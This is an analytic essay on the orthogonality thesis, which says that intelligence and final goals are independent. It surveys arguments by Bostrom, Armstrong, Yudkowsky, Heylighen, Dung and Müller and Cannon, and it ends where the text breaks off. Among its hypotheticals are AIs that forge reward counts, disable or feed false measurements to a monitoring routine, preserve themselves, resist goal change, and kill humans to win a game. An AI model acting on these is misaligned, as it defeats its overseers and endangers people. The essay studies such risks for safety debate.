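# The orthogonality thesis: are intelligence and final goals independent?

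## What the thesis says, and the case that such agents are possible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, claimed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles". Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, on which every point stands for a possible agent. The thesis contradicts many people's hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. If they are right, the builders of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need only make it intelligent for it to become moral.

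Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, whatever the end is. This can be called instrumental intelligence, and he distinguishes it from being reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a twinge on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be superb at planning and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

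A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that it pursues only because it helps to reach a final goal. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom also proposed a companion claim, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same instrumental goals. One such goal is staying in existence, which helps with nearly anything. Another is keeping its present final goals, which is called goal-content integrity, because an agent that comes to want something else will probably stop working for what it wants now.

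The standard example of an agent with a strange final goal is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the example to a paper Bostrom published in 2003. In 2012 Bostrom added the examples of an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi forever.

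Bostrom qualifies the thesis with two phrases. "In principle" limits it to a claim about which agents are logically possible, and he warns in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard, even for people who knew how to build one. "More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to have a very complex goal, because storing the goal takes memory and acting on it takes processing power. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

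Bostrom's thesis is only that such agents are possible. Whether we could build them and whether we are likely to are separate questions. Readers often take the thesis to mean more than it does. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and a comment under one of the polls probably swayed some voters, but people clearly use the term to mean different things. Bostrom himself goes beyond possibility when he remarks that an AI with a simple goal like paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what is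 easier to build, and the thesis doesn't support it.

### One planner, two goals

Bostrom's main argument is that intelligence, in his sense, is skill at searching for plans that work, and such a search can serve any goal.

Take a planner with three parts. A model predicts the outcome of each plan. A scoring rule, which is the planner's goal, gives each predicted outcome a number. A search then picks the plan with the highest score. Suppose the planner has two plans, and the model predicts the following.

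| | Paperclips made | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 900 | 10 |
| Plan B | 200 | 80 |

The planner picks A, by 900 to 200, if the score is the number of paperclips, and B, by 80 to 10, if the score is the number of patients. The score can also mix the two goals. If a treated patient is worth *w* paperclips, plan A scores 900 + 10*w* and plan B scores 200 + 80*w*, so the planner picks B when *w* is greater than 10. The four predictions in the table are the same in every case, so changing the goal changes what the planner does without making it better or worse at predicting.

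This more or less settles the matter for planners that store their goal separately, but it settles much less about systems that learn their goals and skills together. Such a system may have no separate goal to replace. It may also have learned to predict only what mattered for the goal it had, so a planner that had only ever worked on paperclips might be unable to predict what matters for another goal. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post about an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, places full separation at one end of a trade-off, because a completely general system needs far more resources than one adapted to particular tasks. That is a reason to doubt that people will build cleanly separated planners, but not a reason to think them impossible.

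### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, wrote a fuller defence, *General Purpose Intelligence*. In the draft he put online in 2012, he said he was arguing against the instinct that "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". In the published version (2013), he begins his case by conceding that the thesis, taken literally, is false.

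Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, either directly ("I want to be much less efficient!") or through other people, as when an agent wants to impress those who want it to be less efficient. Armstrong also gives the mathematical example of an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of its own more intelligent self. A Gödel statement for a reasoner is, roughly, a true statement that the reasoner cannot prove, so this goal stays out of reach as the agent gets smarter. Other goals are too big for any agent to act on sensibly, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult.

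So Armstrong defends only the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of manageable complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence. He leaves out the low-intelligence half of Bostrom's graph, since one can always make an agent stupider. He also makes no claim about what happens to an agent's goals as its intelligence grows.

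The proviso about complexity excludes more goals than it seems to. One reader of the *General purpose intelligence* draft pointed out that if a goal is a ranking of all possible states of the world, there are uncountably many goals, and any language can express only a vanishingly small fraction of them. "More or less any goal" therefore has to mean nearly any goal that somebody could state, rather than nearly all goals in the mathematical sense. This narrower claim still contradicts the hope, because the goals that worry people are easy to state.

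### Ideal agents

Armstrong begins with agents with unlimited computing power. His main example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent.

At each step, AIXI takes an action and gets an observation and a numerical reward. It does not know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. At the start it gives each world a weight of about 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that world. A world whose shortest program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. As observations come in, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the worlds that made them more likely. It then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, averaged over all the worlds by weight.

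According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under those starting weights, though other agents can get more reward in some worlds. Nobody can run AIXI, because it is incomputable, and the simple ways of approximating it need computing power that grows impossibly fast.

The important point for Armstrong is that AIXI's design does not depend on what the reward is for. If someone can measure a goal and gives AIXI reward when the measure goes up, AIXI will pursue that goal.

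AIXI maximises its reward signal, so if a paperclip counter produces that signal, forging the count is as good as making paperclips. Armstrong's draft ignored this and treated AIXI as a maximiser of any utility function, meaning any rule that scores outcomes. A reader objected, Armstrong accepted the correction, and the published paper refers to measurable goals, with a footnote that sets aside the difficulties of measurement. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since partly addressed this problem in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They extended AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over whole histories of actions and observations, and proved that a best policy exists. But these histories record only what the agent did and saw, so they leave out any paperclips it never sees.

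Armstrong's other ideal agent does better on this point. He imagines a computer outside the universe that understands physics, works out what will happen and advises an obedient helper inside. It could count the actual paperclips if someone could first define a paperclip for it in terms of physics.

Armstrong then extends the argument to agents that could exist in our world. He imagines a super-agent with AIXI's powers and some goal G, whose job is to design a machine that could exist here and would achieve G. It would design the most effective machine that our physics allows, and that machine is the intelligent real-world agent with goal G. The super-agent is impossible, but the machine could still exist because its design would work under our physics.

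The weak point is the assumption that the super-agent succeeds. A perfect designer is sure to find the best machine for G, but if every machine of feasible size did badly with G, the best one would too. So the thought experiment restates the question vividly but doesn't quite answer it. Most of the persuasion comes from the list that follows, of what someone who denies the thesis has to accept. They must accept that there is a goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have, that a human society with huge resources and a million years to work on such an algorithm would fail, and that no training by reward or course of evolution could produce one. They must also accept that a rich society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so itself, which Armstrong finds contrary to everything we know about human nature.

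A reader of the draft answered that these claims are strong when made about any one goal picked in advance, but that someone who denies the thesis need only say they hold for some goal, which is much easier to believe. This is logically correct, but it gives little support to the hope that every highly intelligent agent will be moral. The thesis says "more or less any" goal, which allows for a single odd exception. Someone who expects every such agent to be moral has to say that Armstrong's list holds for making paperclips, enriching a dictator and every other bad goal that anyone can name.

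### The machine that AIXI runs on

A recent preprint, *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (Bennett, 2025), uses AIXI to argue against the thesis. The length of a program depends on which universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, runs it. Changing the machine therefore changes AIXI's starting weights and can make its behaviour arbitrarily good or bad. Bennett treats the machine as a kind of body. He argues that every agent depends on its body in this way and that every body favours some goals over others, so intelligence and goals are not independent. He calls the belief that they are independent "computational dualism", a term from his *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), because it treats software as a mind separate from its hardware, much as Descartes separated mind and body.

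Leike and Hutter (2015) proved the fact about AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and their construction shows where the failure comes from. It starts with any policy that a computer could follow, such as always turning left. It then adds a world, which they call "hell", that behaves normally as long as the agent turns left but gives zero reward forever after the first right turn. Some choices of universal Turing machine give hell an enormous starting weight. To an agent that never turns right, hell looks exactly like the ordinary world, so no observation lowers that weight.

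In their proof, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and hell keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number. If ε = 0.01, that weight is about 99 per cent. Turning right can then be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, so AIXI keeps turning left as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. In pure prediction, changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors, but an agent that has to act may never try the one action that would correct its mistake.

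But AIXI fails here because of its beliefs, and it keeps turning left whether it is rewarded for making paperclips or for helping patients. Leike and Hutter's result does weaken Armstrong's statement that AIXI is the best agent "up to a finite constant", because how well AIXI performs depends on the machine, and someone has to choose a sensible one. The restricted thesis survives because it requires only that some capable agent could exist for each goal, and a defender may choose the agent's body to suit the goal. To refute it, Bennett would need a goal that every possible body serves badly, and it isn't enough that each body favours some goals.

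Bennett's argument counts against a bolder claim, that one could give any goal to a given machine and lose nothing. In the first version of his abstract for *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, he named the "strong" orthogonality thesis as his target. The later version omits the word "strong", but the argument fits the earlier wording better.

### Human-level AI

Agents that could exist might still be beyond our ability to build, so Armstrong turns next to human-level AI, by which he means an AI that does any task at least as well as an average person. (He is willing to exclude tasks that need a body.) He says his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. He instead defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* fairly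 criticizes this phrase as ambiguous. Armstrong seems to mean that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, but readers could easily take him to mean that a highly intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as another.

The thesis is trivially true of any design that has a slot for a utility function. Neural networks and human beings have no such slot, so Armstrong looks for arguments that don't assume one.

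Armstrong starts with the range of human goals, which includes those of saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and crowds who enjoyed public executions. He argues that if we can build human-level AI, we can build one with any goal that a human being has ever had. This follows immediately for a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's brain. For other kinds of AI he calls it a reasonable assumption, because human minds are our only working model of general intelligence and designers will draw on it. One could then make these goals more extreme by rewarding the saint for ever more saintly behaviour, or change them directly by replacing a charity worker's devotion to saving lives with a devotion to paperclips. Armstrong admits that the direct change is more speculative. It also assumes that a goal is stored somewhere in the mind and can be removed without harming the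 rest, which is close to what he set out to show.

His next, more ingenious argument starts from people's instrumental goals, which vary far more than their final ones. People fill in forms, walk dogs and bomb villages as means to other ends. A man with a gun to his head will put all his ability into whatever the gunman demands, and the threat doesn't make him less intelligent. He then imagines an AI with two parts that play these roles. One has human-level intelligence and values its own survival above everything else. The other is a simple routine that measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the first if progress stops. The AI as a whole then works intelligently towards G.

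Whether G is the system's *final* goal depends on what counts as having one. Armstrong uses a loose test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. The combined system passes, but the planner inside it is frightened, cares nothing for G, and has a strong reason to disable the routine or feed it false measurements. The arrangement works only if G is easy to measure and the measurement is hard to fake. AIXI had the same difficulty with its reward signal.

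Armstrong also suggests other ways to create AIs with different goals. Random changes to an AI's code would produce new goals but lower its intelligence somewhat. Evolution could then restore the intelligence, though he grants that it would undo part of the change. Another option is an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate some other agent. Two AIs with different goals could also negotiate a joint goal and act as one. He thinks they would probably lose no ability, since committees of two can work very well. He concludes that we could "nearly certainly" build a human-level AI with any goal that people can understand. The emulation argument supports this for goals that some human has had. For other goals, his case relies on methods that nobody had tried, and "nearly certainly" seems too strong. His last step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, raises the separate question of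 whether goals converge as intelligence grows.

### A stronger version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, formulated a more demanding thesis for Arbital, a reference website. The weak form of Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* is that for any tractable goal, at least one possible agent design pursues it. In the strong form, this agent also need not be complicated, inefficient or defective in any way. The agent is as tractable as its goal, so pursuing paperclips for their own sake is no harder than working out how to get them.

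Yudkowsky tests the thesis by imagining that aliens offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at this as we would be for the money. The strong form would be false if a paperclip maximizer had to be partly blind to its own workings to avoid noticing that its goal is pointless, and this blindness made it a worse planner than an agent working for the money.

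One argument on the page is that the space of possible minds is so large that it must contain almost any kind of mind. A commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. Yudkowsky concedes that the size of the space proves little by itself, and relies more on mathematical models of agents that accept any utility function. Those models use absurd amounts of computing power, but he thinks it would be strange if only the benevolent ones had efficient counterparts.

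In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about efficiency. He granted that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal, but objected that this does not show whether efficient ones are. An agent with an arbitrary goal might constantly have to stop its own internal processes from spreading themselves, while an agent that only wanted to spread could save that effort. Or the best algorithms might fundamentally optimise sensory signals, so that using them for any other purpose would take up a fixed share of the agent's resources. Yudkowsky would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be 95 per cent as efficient as any rival, and he was about 99 per cent confident that it met this standard. Christiano thought that far too confident even if the threshold were 50 per cent, for which he would say only "very likely".

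Christiano thought a small handicap would matter little. In his toy model, two projects race, and chance typically changes a project's productivity by a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap still wins about 48 per cent of the time. Even if the thesis failed, that would not be a reason to expect intelligence to make machines good. Christiano thought that if some goals are incompatible with efficient intelligence, human values are much more likely to be among them than the goal of making paperclips.

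## Would greater intelligence lead to the same goals, or to moral ones?

Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is most vulnerable at the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. People would have to produce a superintelligence through some process, such as directed evolution or an AI repeatedly improving itself, and that process might change the AI's goals as well as its intelligence. He distinguishes two claims. Incompleteness is the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence we build could have. Convergence is the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals, narrower than the range people have now. Incompleteness is enough to contradict the orthogonality thesis, but people usually argue about Convergence.

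Some philosophers defend convergence. Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that to be consistent, any agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, and some AI researchers have built on his argument. Many other people seem to share the intuition. In two of the nine studies in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), participants rated an AI comparable to current models and then read about a breakthrough. When the breakthrough made the AI more intelligent, they then rated it as more moral and more dangerous than before.

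Armstrong suspects that the wording of Convergence makes it sound more plausible than it is. It seems plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all super-efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He repeats an online commentator's question about how strong a chess computer must get before it starts to feed the hungry.

His main argument is a list of what a believer in Convergence has to accept for the vast majority of goals G:

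1. A superintelligence with goal G could exist.
2. There is some agent with goal G that could build a superintelligence.
3. Any attempt by that agent to build a superintelligence with goal G would fail, and the result would come to have some other goal.
4. This would happen even if the builder knew about the problem and tried to prevent it.
5. An agent with goal G that made itself more intelligent in steps could not keep G.

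The first two items are conclusions of Armstrong's earlier arguments, so a critic of those arguments could reject these items too. The other three are hard to believe. Goal-content integrity gives the builder a strong reason to stop the goal from changing, and a builder with immoral goals would design its AI not to care about morality.

An agent that wants to preserve its goal may still fail. Armstrong replies that such failures are no evidence for Convergence. If builders aim for goal G and miss, accidents and faulty code should produce a wider variety of goals. A believer in Convergence has to explain why the failures would all produce the same goals.

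Armstrong admits that his argument is weaker against Incompleteness, the claim that highly intelligent agents can't have some types of goal, because this is more plausible than the claim that they can't have nearly all types. But Incompleteness gives little reason to hope that intelligence would make machines moral, unless the goals they can't have include all the dangerous ones.

### The oracle argument

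Armstrong also argues that if the thesis is false, nobody can build an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose somebody did build one and connected it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI could ask the Oracle what each of its possible actions would lead to, and take the one that did most for G. Together, the two would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies this has to say that only AIs with certain goals can predict consequences well, and that they would lose the ability if their goals changed.

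The pair chooses only among actions that the human-level AI has thought of, so it could miss a plan that only a superintelligence would devise. Armstrong doesn't discuss this limitation. The human-level AI could ask the Oracle to suggest plans, but then a superintelligence would be planning for G, and believers in Convergence doubt that it would do so for every G. They could also say that the Oracle would develop its own goals and slant its answers. The argument works well if an accurate and obedient Oracle is possible, but much of the dispute is about whether it is.

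Another of Armstrong's tricks is to offer a benevolent superintelligence a large reward for working towards goal G for a day, switch it off that evening, and repeat the offer to a fresh copy the next morning. He concedes that this may not work, but argues that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe that no trick would.

### Values that evolved

Animals seem to be a counterexample to any clean separation of intelligence and values. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry. The taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that it is poisonous, and evolution produced the two together.

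Heylighen thinks that any intelligence needs values of this kind to tell it what to ignore. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in 30<sup>60</sup> ways (about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>), more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more possibilities than chess, and the difficulty of picking out the few that matter is known as the frame problem. According to Heylighen, an agent that judged everything by a single goal, such as making paperclips, could never consider every possibility.

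But chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and all they do is try to win at chess. They look a limited distance ahead, estimate how promising each position is, and drop most of the possibilities. So an agent does need a filter, but the filter can suit a goal unrelated to survival. Heylighen would reply that such shortcuts work only in narrow domains. A filter broad enough for the whole world may not be able to serve every possible goal, but the frame problem doesn't show this. On his own account, evolution produced an animal's many values under the single standard of fitness.

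Heylighen argues that large language models pick up human values along with human knowledge because they learn by predicting human writing. He doesn't claim that AI systems have evolved values, since they have no body to keep alive and, he thinks, no inherent goals. If asked to maximise paperclip production, a language model wouldn't suggest using people as raw material, because hardly anything in its training makes that a plausible answer. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

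This is a good reason to expect a model trained on human writing to start out with something like human values. It doesn't show that intelligence leads to those values, since developers can change the same model's values with further training. Myers and Everett say that more capable models tend to match human moral intuitions better, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that capable models without it don't show the same match. The thesis allows for such a correlation. Heylighen also describes language models as taking their goals from whoever writes the prompt, somewhat like Armstrong's Oracle.

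Evolution might also lead different species to the same morality. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, gives the example of a rule against killing members of one's own group, which any social species is likely to adopt because groups without it tend to die out. She recognises that an AI might stop needing to cooperate with people and might be able to delete its moral sense. She replies that we would refuse a pill that stopped us caring about babies, even for a reward, because we care about babies now. An AI that cared about people might likewise refuse to remove that concern. That seems right, but a paperclip maximizer would, for the same reason, refuse a pill that made it care about babies. The thought experiment shows how an agent could keep good values, but not how it could acquire them.

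*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, predicts that agents will converge on valuing intelligence for its own sake, rather than on morality. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but argues that it would probably lose to its competitors. Each time its understanding of physics changed, it would have to work out again what counts as a paperclip, while rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would have no such burden. This challenges Arbital's strong form of the thesis, in which an odd goal doesn't make an agent any less efficient. The essay doesn't estimate the size of the burden, which may be tiny. A paperclip maximizer with a big enough lead could also win before the competition had any effect, and the essay treats this possibility as the real crux. If the essay is right, the winners would care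 about becoming more intelligent and would have no particular reason to care about us.

There are also possibilities between full convergence and none. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, credits Armstrong with picturing an agent's final goal, which may change over time, as tracing a path through the space of possible goals. The path could end at almost any point if the orthogonality thesis is right, while all paths end at the same point if every superintelligence adopts the one true morality. But there might be several stable end points, each with its own "basin of attraction", the set of starting goals that lead to it. Developers couldn't then give a superintelligence any goal they liked, but they could try to learn which end points are good for people and start the AI in the right basin. The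 path might also never settle. Nobody knows which of these is true, and it may depend on how people build the AI.

### If there are moral truths

Moral realism would explain why goals converge despite their builders' efforts, because every superintelligence would discover the same truths. The argument has three premises:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
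2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Any superintelligence that knew them would act on them.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The argument needs all three premises. Suppose a superintelligence's only goal is to win at the board game Go, and it works out that it would win more often if it killed everyone. If the first premise is false, there is no independent fact that killing them is wrong. If only the second is false, there is such a fact, but the machine may never learn it. If only the third is false, the machine learns that killing everyone is wrong and does it anyway, because its goal is still to win at Go.

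The third premise is stronger than moral internalism as philosophers usually define it. Internalism says that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be morally required is at least somewhat motivated to do it, but a strong desire to win at Go can outweigh a weak motive. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither.

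Sekatskaya accepts that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to act on it. She says only that there is "a decent chance" that people and AI would agree about values if moral realism is true. Yet she concludes that an AI with genuine agency would depart from our values only where they were mistaken. This doesn't follow if free agents can knowingly do wrong, as she says they can.

Two of the premises, moral realism and internalism, have considerable support among metaethicists, who specialise in the nature of morality. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which Dung cites, 65.35 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. On motivation, 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism and 44.80 per cent towards externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be required and feel no motivation to do it. The survey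 had no question on whether moral truths are knowable.

Multiplying 65.35 per cent by 41.18 per cent gives the share of metaethicists who hold both views, about 27 per cent, only if realists are as likely as everyone else to be internalists. Dung thinks realists are more likely to be externalists, in which case the true share is below 27 per cent. If the same people answered both questions, the two percentages alone allow anything from about 7 to 41 per cent. Any of these figures would measure how many metaethicists hold both views, not the probability that the views are true.

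### Keeping the thesis without Hume

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs cannot motivate anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could believe every moral truth and still have no motive to act on any of them, so the third premise fails. Hume's theory is controversial, but Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

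He suggests three ways. First, moral beliefs might motivate an agent to some extent, but a stronger standing desire, say for paperclips, might override them. Second, an agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the motivating beliefs. Third, it might be possible to build a powerful optimising system so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

The first way fails if moral knowledge always overrides other motives, as the third premise of the realist argument requires. The second is the most useful because it remains possible even then. Bostrom says that an agent might be perfect at choosing means to its ends and still lack some faculty needed to fully understand morality. The third comes close to assuming the thesis, since Bostrom adds that one would have to be able to build such a system to pursue any given goal.

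Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. The man has no false beliefs that would explain this preference. He knows that the pain will be just as bad on a Tuesday, and that he will be the one who feels it. If he is irrational, it is because he fails to respond to a reason he has. A highly intelligent machine could fail to respond to moral reasons in the same way.

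### The amoralist

Dung grants the strong version of internalism for the sake of argument, but replies that we can infer very little from it about what a machine would do. His example is the amoralist, who understands moral theory very well but isn't moved by it, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives other people excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it.

Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist. They say that when the professor calls an act wrong, the professor isn't making a sincere moral judgement, and is perhaps only reporting what other people call wrong. On this reading, internalism is a rule about what counts as a moral judgement. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would imply that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, but it would not rule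 out the killing.

A machine can understand ethics whatever its final goal is, because understanding morality is different from caring about it. This also answers *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which presents a language model's understanding of ethics and human intentions as an apparent challenge to the thesis.

A realist can object that Dung has only shifted the problem. A superintelligence is supposed to surpass us in ethics as well as in other domains. If making a sincere moral judgement involves being motivated by it, then a machine that is never motivated in this way has failed to understand something that ordinary people understand. The realist may compare the machine to a genius who denies evolution. We can imagine such a person, but we expect general reasoning ability to correct such mistakes. A machine that could take over the world would also have to know a great deal of mathematics,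 and if it can discover mathematical truths, which nobody can observe directly, it should be able to discover moral ones.

Mistakes about mathematics or evolution make a machine worse at achieving its goals. If it is wrong about evolution, for example, it will make bad predictions about how bacteria become resistant to drugs. Indifference to suffering doesn't make its plans any worse, because a machine that doesn't care about suffering can still predict how people will suffer and what they will do about it. So there is no reason to expect that making the machine better at planning would make it care.

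The realist can insist that a machine with this gap isn't really intelligent, but that changes the meaning of "intelligence" and doesn't affect Bostrom's thesis, which is about instrumental intelligence. The machine could be just as dangerous under either definition. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "wisdom" to mean the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, and argues that a system can have intelligence without it.

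A more modest objection is that intelligence and morality might develop together in practice. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's 2020 suggestion, based partly on cognitive deficits in psychopaths, that responding well to evidence and responding well to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove the second ability from a machine without damaging its general problem-solving. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. This is a good answer if Railton means only skill, but a weaker one if responding to moral considerations includes caring about them. Even then, Railton's suggestion would make an immoral superintelligence unlikely rather than impossible, and evidence about human psychopaths may have little bearing on machines that learn differently.

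### Uncertainty about realism

Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks that nobody should be certain either way. He argues that the possibility of its being true lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it. He makes the point in words, but it is easy to write down. Let *t* be the probability that all three premises hold together, *r* the risk of catastrophe if they don't, and *s* the risk if they do. Then

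total risk = (1 − *t*) × *r* + *t* × *s*.

Since *s* can't be negative, the total is at least (1 − *t*) × *r*. If *t* is 25 per cent and *r* is 10 per cent, the total is at least 7.5 per cent. Because *t* is the probability that all three premises are true, someone who thought *r* was high would have to be almost certain of all three, not just of moral realism, to stop worrying.

There are two reasons to think *s* is more than zero. First, an AI might be able to overpower humanity before it became a superintelligence, as Dung notes, and so before it had learned what is right. Second, true morality might not favour human survival. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) argues that if moral realism is true, the correct ethics will probably seem quite alien to us.

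Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says we should produce as much pleasure, minus suffering, as possible. A machine that acted on it would try to turn all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the machine would replace us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe becomes hedonium and humanity keeps the Milky Way. But people could bring this about only if they could choose the machine's values, which they can't do if the Tall Order is true.

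## Müller and Cannon's charge that the argument uses two meanings of intelligence

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can answer many objections by pointing out that it is only about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who warn about superintelligence don't keep to that meaning. Their paper appeared in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, online in 2021 and in print in 2022. It reconstructs the standard argument that AI is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival:

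1. Singularity claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Conclusion: superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think both of the argument's premises are true, provided that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. They object that the conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes between the two.

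Müller and Cannon say the singularity claim is about general intelligence, which is human-like intelligence across all domains and includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. They trace the claim to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than us at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would design still better ones. The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, is about instrumental intelligence. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the thesis covers only part of a superintelligence's intelligence, and the rest might still limit its goals.

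### One meaning in both premises

The argument would work if a single meaning made both premises true, so Müller and Cannon try each in turn.

Müller and Cannon argue that if both premises are about general intelligence, a superintelligence should be at least as capable as people are of reflecting on its goals and revising them for moral reasons. Even a person brought up to make as many paperclips as possible could decide against that goal. A defender of the thesis would have to say that a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals, or wouldn't, or would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the change. Since people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, Müller and Cannon think the defender needs substantial new arguments.

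Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon grant that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible but doubt that it would be dangerous. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they process nothing beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that works out that it would win more often with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and perhaps no human beings. To reach that conclusion, the computer has to step outside its "frame", the range of things it treats as relevant to its problem. An adult also steps outside the frame when she lets a child win at chess, because she sees that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it.

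Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem stays roughly "fight and stay alive". The general must keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI needs the general's kind of intelligence to pose an existential risk, and that an AI able to move between frames so freely should also be able to question its goals.

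But the general never asks whether the war is worth winning. She gives up a battle to help win the war, so she changes an instrumental goal and keeps her final one. The example shows that a dangerous AI would need a wide view of its situation, but not whether such a view would lead an agent to question its final goal.

### The Go program

Müller and Cannon next imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and list fourteen thoughts it might have. The standard argument assumes that the program can have four of these: that it won't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that dominating the world would help, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. It also assumes that the program can't have the other ten, including "Some things are more important than me winning at Go" and "Some goals are better than others". This division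 seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon. They ask why a program that can work out that bribery is relevant can't also work out that it should reflect on its goals.

The ten closed thoughts, though, mix facts with judgments about what to do. One of them is "Stabbing the human hurts them, and should thus be avoided", other things being equal. The first half is a fact about people, which a program that has to outwit people should know. Only the second half tells the program what to do, and it doesn't help the program win at Go. The four open thoughts are all about what would help it win. So learning what leads to winning is fairly clearly different from deciding whether winning matters, and the difference doesn't depend on what the program can understand.

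### Two repairs

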